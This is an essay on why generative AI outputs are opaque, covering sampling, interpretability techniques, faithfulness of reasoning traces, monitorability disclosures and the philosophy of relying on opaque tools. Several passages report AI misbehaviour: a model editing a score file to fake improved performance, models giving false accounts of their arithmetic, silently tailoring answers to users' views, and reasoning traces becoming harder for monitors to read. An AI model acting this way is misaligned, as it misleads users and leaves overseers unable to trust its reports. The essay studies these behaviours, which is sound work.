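# Accepting the Opacity of Generative AI: Reliance, Judgement, and Creative and Ethical Decisions

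## What a user cannot see when a generative model answers

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. People use these systems to draft letters, illustrate books, look up symptoms and ask whether they were wrong in a family argument. They mostly act on the result without knowing how the software arrived at it, and the engineers who built it can often explain only a little more.

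This condition is usually called opacity. A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow its steps from input to output. Someone who is aware of that ignorance and uses the output anyway accepts opacity. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on what is hidden, from whom, and whether anyone could uncover it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes language models and image, audio and video generators as opaque both in practice and in principle. This strong claim covers several kinds of ignorance, some of which a company could end by publishing a document.

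### How the software produces text and pictures

A language model is a program that predicts upcoming tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) gives the standard expression, P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. To compute these probabilities, the program passes the text so far through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses billions of stored numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gives more probability to the token that came next in a huge collection of text. Developers then train the model further on sample instructions and answers, and on judgements of which answers are better.

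When a user sends a prompt, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it out. The program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

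Suppose the text so far is "Time is a" and the model gives "river" a probability of 0.62, "thief" 0.14, "weaver" 0.09 and "sculptor" 0.06, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest (the numbers are invented). A common setting, top-p 0.9, keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 0.9, which here means these four. The program rescales their probabilities to 0.68, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07 and draws a random number between 0 and 1. Any number below 0.68 gives "river", while 0.70, for example, gives "thief". Reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before their final answer, produce that text by the same loop.

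Many image generators use a different method called diffusion. In training, a program mixes a known amount of random noise into a captioned picture and has a network estimate which part of the mixture is noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. After training on enough pictures with enough different amounts of noise, the network makes useful estimates even when the picture is almost entirely obscured. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts some of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats this, commonly for a few dozen steps. At each step, the network also receives the prompt, converted into numbers, which steers its estimates toward pictures with similar captions. Starting from different noise gives a different picture. Other generators build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

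### What the procedure leaves unexplained

These mechanisms are public knowledge. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, explains them in detail and recommends understanding them as a way to avoid both excessive trust and blanket dismissal. That understanding serves this purpose well, but it helps much less when a user wants to know where a particular answer came from.

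For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fifty times each. A typical reply was "Time is a river, ceaselessly flowing, carrying us along its currents." In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,150 of these replies from 43 models and found a river in 90.2 percent of them. They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor "about time" and found a river in 80.5 percent of 750 replies. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They dispute the original claim that the replies fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers; weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the older set.

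The procedure explains the choice of "river" only by its high probability, which restates the finding. The natural guess is that English prose often compares time to a river and the model has learned the cliché. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated the cause. They took a small model that had only been pretrained and trained it on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphor exercises, none of which involved the topics or images under study. The model still favoured a particular image for four of the five topics they tested. They then added one exercise comparing time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river in 48 of 100 tries, and it adopted the sandwich comparison only when they repeated the exercise five to seven times. They conclude that the preference for certain images comes from pretraining and that later training reveals or strengthens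 it.

This shows when the cause operates, but not what it is. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and her co-authors found that how often a phrase occurs in the pretraining text does not by itself predict which images a model converges on. The cliché theory may be part of the explanation, but it isn't all of it, at least for the models they examined. They leave the other factors to future work.

Users can easily confuse how a model computed an output with why it gave that output rather than another. The first question has the same answer for every output, which is the loop described above. The answer to the second depends on which alternative the user has in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws here on the philosopher Peter Lipton, for whom explaining why P happened rather than Q means citing a causal difference between them. The model produced a river rather than a thief on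 this occasion because the random draw came out below 0.68; a draw of 0.70 would have produced the thief. That explanation is complete, and it can be checked if the operator logged the draw, but hardly anyone who asks wants it. The model produces a river rather than a sandwich on nearly every occasion because of something in the weights, and the user can't trace the cause any further. Of the 750 newer replies, 132 offered a menu of several metaphors instead of one. This presumably depends on how each developer trained its models to format answers, since five of the fifteen models accounted for most of the menus.

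The third question, whether the answer is any good, is separate. Any reader can see that the river metaphor is clear and apt, but overused, without knowing what a model weight is. Judging a drug dose or a point of law is much harder because it requires knowledge of medicine or law, which an explanation of the model's computation would not supply.

### Where the opacity comes from

Burrell's (2016) classification of the sources of opacity is the most widely used. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list her three sources as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The remedies for these three sources differ a good deal.

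Companies that run chatbots withhold key details of their models and training data that they could disclose. They may also change a deployed system over time, so yesterday's answer may have come from a version that no longer exists. The companies decide how much of each computation to show, too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes how users commonly receive only the finished text, without the probabilities behind each token. Some programming interfaces provide those probabilities, so withholding them is a design choice and not a technical limit, though the industry is moving toward showing less. In the invented example above, a user who saw "river 0.62, thief 0.14" would learn something about how close the alternatives came. Calling a system proprietary does not answer a question about its error rates, and the legal scholar Cofone's essay *The Black Box is Usually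 a Choice* (2026) argues that anyone who withholds such information should have to justify withholding each item.

Teaching would remove the opacity that comes from technical illiteracy, or the user could hire an expert instead, because the knowledge exists and the user only lacks it. Readers who followed the account of sampling above already understand a little more of how a model answers.

Scale is the hardest source of opacity to remove. All 43 models behind the 90.2 percent figure are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights, the numbers that make up the model. A trained specialist who has the files still cannot read off why the answer is a river. Zednik (2019) gives two reasons in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The weights interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow how one input becomes one output. The patterns that would make a good explanation, something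 like a concept of flowing water, also do not map neatly onto individual weights, so reading a list of weights does not reveal them. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computation, tries to recover those patterns and has made some headway. It needs disclosure and teaching, but these cannot recover the patterns by themselves.

Complexity does not excuse every failure to explain a system. Cofone points out that engineers who cannot explain a particular output can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs.

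*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) supplied the definition that most of this literature starts from. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher writing about simulations in science, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and can change over time. The process behind an answer can be opaque to the user, somewhat less so to the developer, and less so to both in five years. Secrecy and technical illiteracy produce ordinary opacity, which can be reduced. A model's scale may make it essentially opaque, but Zednik reads Humphreys's "impossible" as a practical matter of limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could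 reduce this opacity too.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) gives a sharper definition of opacity that suits language models. A process is opaque when a person lacks access to the steps of its justification and cannot survey them. One condition can hold without the other, since publishing a model's weights gives access, but nobody can survey billions of numbers.

Which elements count as relevant also depends on the person. Someone who wants a line for a eulogy and a developer who wants fewer rivers in the model's output need to know different things about the same output, and one could know enough while the other did not. "All of the relevant elements" is also a very demanding standard. By that standard, much ordinary machinery is opaque to the people who use it, and so are other people's minds. The definition therefore describes a nearly universal condition without settling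 when it should worry anyone.

### The charge that "black box" is an excuse

Some critics think talk of opacity is evasive. Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The Black Box Myth* that people do know how language models work: the models associate words in a vast mathematical space and continue a prompt with text that fits it. In his view, talk of mystery makes a statistical product look like a mind. It also diverts attention from things that companies could reveal but withhold as a matter of policy, such as training data, the hidden instructions that precede a user's prompt, and the rules for filtering answers. He distinguishes transparency, which is disclosure about a system, from interpretability, and thinks the public needs transparency most.

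The standard reply is that knowing how a model works in general does not explain why it produced a particular output. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no idea, at a precise level, why it picks some words over others. They chose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, but not the mechanisms that developed as a result. He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but cannot predict the shape.

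Amodei has an interest here, since his company sells both the opaque product and the promise of one day seeing inside it. But the reply doesn't depend on his word. Salvaggio concedes its main point, that how a model derives specific correlations from its training data remains unclear. He goes too far, though, in claiming that whatever appears most often in the data appears most often in the output. If that were true, the general workings would explain the river, and the preliminary result from Fortier and colleagues is evidence that they don't.

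*Where the goblins came from* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins in their answers. Use of the word rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff eventually noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The company had trained that personality with an automatic reward. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin above answers that didn't. The pattern then spread to conversations where nobody had selected the personality.

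Salvaggio could rightly point out that the cause was a design decision, recorded in company files that no user could open. Amodei could reply, equally rightly, that the people who made the decision had every file and fully understood how such models work, yet did not know they had done it and needed months to find out. OpenAI's finding also explains only why goblins became more common, not why one appeared in one person's answer and not in the next person's.

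### What caused an answer, and what supports it

The goblin investigation produced a provenance explanation, which is an account of what caused a model to produce an output or, in this case, a run of outputs. A justification explains why an output is correct or good, whatever caused it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* quotes two questions from the computer scientists Biran and McKeown that show the difference: "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and "why should we believe the prediction is correct?"

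For "Time is a river", the provenance explanation, as far as anyone can give it, is that pretraining made "river" likely after "Time is a", later training made it more likely, and random sampling then selected it. The justification is that time, like a river, runs one way and carries people along. A person writing a eulogy could use the line on the strength of the justification alone. The provenance explanation gives no reason to think the metaphor apt, but it does give a writer who wants to sound original a reason to avoid it, because most people who ask will get the same metaphor.

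In law, explanation and justification belong together. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as the factors that led to a decision, and a justification as those factors together with an account of why the decision is right. A judge who gives reasons is supposed to both explain and justify the ruling, and a litigant who learned that the stated reasons had played no part in it would have grounds for complaint. No such presumption applies to a language model. A user who asks a chatbot why it used "river" as a metaphor may well read that the image conveys flow and irreversibility. That is a decent justification, but it is phrased as an account of how the word was chosen, and the program produced it the same way it produced the metaphor, one token at a time.

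## What can be found out about how one output was produced

Checking a chatbot's explanation of its own answer means comparing the explanation with what the network computed, and reading the weights doesn't help. Researchers at Anthropic can now make part of that comparison for some outputs, using a technique called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

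### Tracing the steps behind one word

A simple case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised the ending from a nearly identical sentence in its training data, and the output would look the same either way.

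The network computes in stages called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and units called neurons process the information at each position. A single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons tells a reader very little. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the neurons with a different set of units, called features. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

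‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the features' activity)

Here y is the neurons' output, ŷ is the imitation, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term pushes the imitation to be accurate, and the second pushes it to use few features at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one position. Many features respond to things a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

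They then rebuild the model's computation on one prompt, with features in place of neurons. They copy the attention patterns from the original run, and wherever the features fall short of what the neurons did, they add a correction, called an error node. The rebuilt version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. With attention held fixed, the influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

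A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The influence of feature s on feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the strength of its connection to t. The total input to t is the sum of all such influences. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 1 to the same feature. They contribute 2 and 3, so the "Texas" feature accounts for two fifths of their combined push toward "Austin".

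The full set of influences is called an attribution graph, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program prunes the graph, keeping the parts that most affect the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram. The diagram for Dallas shows that the model used two paths at once, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin.

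All of this describes the imitation. To test whether it also holds for the model itself, the researchers intervened in the original network. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This gives an experimentally supported causal explanation of why the original answer was "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

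### A rhyme and a sum

The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since the model produces one token at a time, a natural guess is that it improvised until the end of the line and then found a word that both rhymed and made sense, and this was the researchers' first hypothesis.

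The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it". Before the second line had any words, features for the rhyming sound had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the words in between. They fed into features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable, and a line containing "like" can easily end with the name of an animal.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break produced a line that ended in "habit". When the researchers injected a feature for "green" from another poem at the line break, the line ended in "green". Injecting it at other positions had no effect. They repeated the injections, with "rabbit" and "green", on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In one poem, a second line about a "peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant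 green". However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the features sometimes fail to capture the plan.

A user could not have learned from reading the poem why it includes the word "like", because an improvised line may be identical to a planned one.

The sum is more troubling for anyone who relies on a model's account of itself. The model was asked for 36 + 59 in one word and answered 95. The graph contains two main parallel routes. One uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The other route uses approximate values, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. Together, the two routes give 95, the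 number near 92 that ends in 5.

Interfering with the network mostly supported this. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but takes its last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

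The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it does not appear in the graph. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model's explanation can differ from its method because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of doing sums came from the automatic adjustment of its weights.

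The reply is a good justification, because anyone can follow the carrying and confirm that 95 is right. But it is a false account of how the answer was produced, and the user cannot tell, because a true account would have had the same wording.

### How often tracing works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is difficult to quantify precisely. Their published cases all come from that quarter, and even in those they think they have captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The rabbit and sum cases therefore prove that such mechanisms exist, but don't show how common they are.

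Some of the failures come from the imitation. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest set of features for a smaller research model without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 percent of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was very confident. The error nodes correct the output, but they are uninterpretable. In one example with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the response back to its source.

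Attention causes a different kind of failure, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues give the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the letter to features that are active on option B but shows little else. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is what a reader would most want to know, because that information is in the attention patterns.

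The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes an inactive feature explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that a familiar name switches off. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact, it may invent one. To explain a particular invention, a researcher has to know why these features were inactive, and must already suspect them to include them in the graph. The standard graph therefore omits an explanation that users given a made-up reference would presumably want.

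A graph of this kind also takes the weights as they are, so it could not explain how pretraining produced them. Applied to "Time is a river", it might show which features raised "river" above "thief", but not why pretraining had made the network more likely to produce "river", which is what Fortier and her co-authors were trying to find out.

### Reading unspoken words inside the network

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a second technique, the Jacobian lens, which gives less detail than an attribution graph but is much quicker to read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

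At every layer and every position in the text, the network holds its intermediate state as a long list of numbers, h. A small change to h will change the final state, from which the model computes its scores for the next word, both at that position and at later ones. The researchers measured these effects on a thousand samples of text and averaged them to get one table of numbers for each layer:

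J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the final state changes as the intermediate state changes. Multiplying a particular h by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of the words that this state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging filters out effects specific to one text.

The words at the top of the list don't have to appear in the prompt or the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. They also found the rhyme word of a couplet in the lens at the start of the line, and replacing it changed the whole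 line. These results, from a different technique and a newer model, support what the rabbit graph suggested two model generations earlier.

The researchers call the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, but the model's statements about itself depend heavily on it. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They took the internal pattern for a different item and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping in the inside part put the different item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping in the outside part did so in 5 percent, although that part makes up about 93 percent of the pattern.

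Much of the model's other processing does not use the J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The information that governs what a model does can therefore differ from the information that governs what it reports, which is one way a sincere-sounding explanation could be wrong.

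The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache connect this with the sum in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited. They suggest that the J-space resembles human introspection in this respect, since people also invent accounts of mental processes they cannot access, but they add that the evidence for models is not yet sufficient. The idea is plausible, but Anthropic's researchers would have to run the lens on 36 + 59, and on the explanation that follows it, to establish it. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the results on an open-weight model. This replication is welcome because most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own products.

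The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Its results also need a good deal of interpretation. During tests before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" over the sentence in which it decided on the edit. From the word "realistic", Anthropic infers that the model was probably trying to make the figures look plausible.

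Less can be found out about how a picture was generated. The lens registered a face when Sonnet 4.5 processed an image of one, but that image was the input to a language model. The lens labels internal states with words the model might go on to write, so it would not work in this form on an image-generating diffusion model, whose network outputs estimates of noise. Neither the lens nor circuit tracing, as Anthropic has used it, helps explain why a generated portrait has a scar.

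### What the model writes before it answers

Reasoning models produce intermediate text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, without being asked to. This text is to some extent a record of how the model reached its answer, since each token of the trace goes into the computation of the next. But some of what shaped the answer may never appear in it. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a stated explanation reflects the factors that produced the output, and they can test it without looking inside the network.

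Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the professor. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that both models' traces often omitted what had influenced the answer, with faithfulness rates as low as 25 percent for some types of hint.

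Young's own study covers 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six types of hint. He collected 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, and searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4 percent of cases, only the trace did in 55.4 percent, only the answer did in 0.5 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. Someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

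| Model | Answers that followed the hint | Hint in the trace but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 565 | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 925 | 36.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 635 | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 745 | 32.2% |
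| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

The type of hint also affected where it was mentioned. When the hint was a professor's opinion, it was mentioned in both the answer and the trace in 58.8 percent of the cases where the answer followed it. When the hint was information the model should not have had, such as a leaked answer key, it was mentioned only in the trace in 62.7 percent of cases.

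Young counts a case whenever the answer matches the hint, so some cases may be mistakes that the model would have made anyway. His search words include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. This would exaggerate the gap between the two. For the same reason, comparing the 88 percent of traces that mention a hint in his study with the 25 percent from 2025 doesn't show that newer models are more faithful. Young notes from a companion study that the measured rate can change by as much as 30 percentage points depending on how traces are classified.

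Mentioning a hint is also a weak standard. A trace can note that the user is a conservative, and then argue for a conservative position throughout, without ever recording a decision to suit the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, look for that decision. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, together with evidence of the user's own leanings. They kept only cases in which the same model, without the evidence, had taken no firm position. This deals with one of the weaknesses in Young's count. Their main measure is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference silently:

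silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 60 percent of those have a trace that records the decision, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent of all answers.

The evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an assistant program fetches the user's emails. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model had to infer them. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and also less often when they had to infer the user's views. The gap between tool and message evidence ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was also more common in every model when the evidence came through a tool, and telling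 the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. A language model did the scoring, and a second one gave higher rates but the same overall pattern.

The result matters in everyday use because assistants increasingly read a person's mail, notes and browsing history. An answer that leans toward the user's politics is harder to spot when the user never mentioned politics in the conversation.

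Circuit tracing can occasionally reveal how a model reached an answer when its written reasoning is misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, by 5. They told it that a person had done the calculation by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The circuit graph showed that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, working backwards from the answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's working changed to match. When the problem instead used the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, changing the suggestion did not affect the result. The researchers chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find, and they could not trace why the model attended to the suggestion.

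### Who gets to look

Developers have recently begun to report that traces reveal less than they used to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its system card, the company's account of the model's tests and risks, states that the model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well someone can detect what the model is doing by reading the trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote this passage and add that, according to OpenAI, the set of tasks that Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Press reports attributed this to a change in the network's design that allows more computation before each word, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Google DeepMind has said that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor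 than its past models, though the traces are still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

The companies mainly worry about failing to catch harmful behaviour. OpenAI believes that monitoring the traces would probably have exposed its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, had the monitoring been running. But the change also affects explanation, because nobody can read a step that the model no longer needs to write down, even if the rest of the trace is accurate.

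Outsiders have few ways to check these reports. Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five things: whether qualified third parties can see the raw traces and the relevant details of the network's design, how legible the traces are, how faithful they are, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the traces add to watching what the model does. They compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. None of the three reports all five, but each item is reported by at least one of them, which undercuts any claim that disclosure is impractical. Most of the published figures come from the companies' own private tests, so nobody else can easily reproduce them.

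How much a person can learn about an output therefore depends heavily on their access and resources. Circuit tracing requires the model's weights, a set of features that is expensive to train, and a lot of expert time. For Claude, only Anthropic's staff and people to whom Anthropic gives access can do it. Researchers elsewhere can do the same with open-weight models. Many more people can use the Jacobian lens, since Anthropic has released code for it and there is an interactive demonstration on open-weight models. A user can try it there, but not on the closed model that drafted her letter.

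An auditor with access to raw traces can run planted-hint tests and look for influences that the answers omit. An auditor who also had access to the model's internal states could apply the lens, as Anthropic did to Opus 4.6. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, to have this deeper access. They accept that companies can legitimately decline to publish raw traces, because competitors could train their own models on them and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information.

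Users of commercial chatbots typically see the answer and perhaps a summary of the trace. The summary can omit the one sentence that mattered, and even a perfect summary lacks whatever the trace left out. But users can apply the logic of the planted hint without special access. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and mentions that she is sure he can't. The chatbot agrees with her. She can then ask again without giving her opinion, in several new conversations because the sampling is random. If the chatbot now mostly answers that he can keep it, her opinion was probably one of the causes of the first answer, even if the summary doesn't mention it. She would still have to check the lease and the law to find out which answer is right.

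## The argument for relying on a system one cannot inspect

If the tenant took her lease to a lawyer instead, she probably couldn't follow all of the lawyer's reasoning either, and few people would call her unreasonable for acting on the advice. Philosophers who defend the use of opaque systems start from cases like hers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People reasonably rely on experts, drugs and instruments whose workings they do not understand.
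2. What makes this reasonable is evidence that the expert, drug or instrument is reliable for the purpose at hand.
3. Therefore, the opacity of a system does not by itself make it unreasonable to rely on that system.

The conclusion removes one objection to using a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't show that anyone should use that answer. Showing that would require evidence that the chatbot is reliable, which is harder to get for a generative model than for a drug or a thermometer.

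### Experts and medicines

*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) develops the comparison with experts. A family may leave home before a hurricane because of a forecast that none of them could check. People act on warnings about carbon monoxide without knowing any chemistry. Ross builds on the philosopher John Hardwig, who in 1985 described a layperson who has not done the research behind a claim, is not competent to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and may not understand how that evidence supports the claim. Hardwig thinks this person can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the claim. If so, it is rational for her to believe the expert, and it may be more rational than trusting her own conclusion when she disagrees.

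A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis can still have good reasons to trust her doctor, and these come mostly from institutions. She knows that medical boards examine doctors, license them and sometimes revoke their licences. She can also ask for a second opinion, and agreement among doctors who trained separately is a fair sign that they are right. Ross concludes that people often want transparency as a proxy for trustworthiness, so other evidence of trustworthiness could serve the same purpose.

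One objection is that doctors usually care about their patients, and a program doesn't. Ross replies that trust in experts rests on their expertise and on the institutions that verify it, not on faith in their goodness. This is partly right, but licensing works in part because doctors can lose their careers. A model has nothing to lose, though the company selling it does. A patient can also ask her doctor for reasons and expect them to reflect, at least partly, how the doctor decided, whereas a chatbot's stated reasons may be unrelated to how it reached its answer, as in the case of 36 + 59.

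Drugs are a better comparison because nobody expects good intentions or honest reasons from them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still uncertain why it works. Some treatments with convincing explanations, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work. When causes are this poorly understood, a well-tested result can deserve more confidence than a plausible explanation. Rejecting the more accurate of two diagnostic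 systems because it is opaque could therefore lead to avoidable deaths.

But regulators approve a drug for a particular condition and dose, after trials on particular kinds of patients. Testers can evaluate a program that looks for disease in retinal scans in a similar way, by comparing its results with known diagnoses. A general chatbot is harder to test this way because it has no specific stated use.

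Testing can also measure the wrong thing. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network was better than simpler models at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, but that it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. As defenders of opaque systems can point out, the network was accurate about deaths under normal care, and nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care. But a doctor who can see that a model treats asthma as a good sign is likely to notice the problem before anyone gets hurt, while a doctor using an opaque model can't see this, even when the accuracy figures are correct.

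### What counts as evidence of reliability

*Grounds for trust* turns the appeal to reliability into a theory, which Durán and Formanek call computational reliabilism. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she doesn't follow its steps.

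She does need grounds for calling it reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of them:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the software correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real thing.
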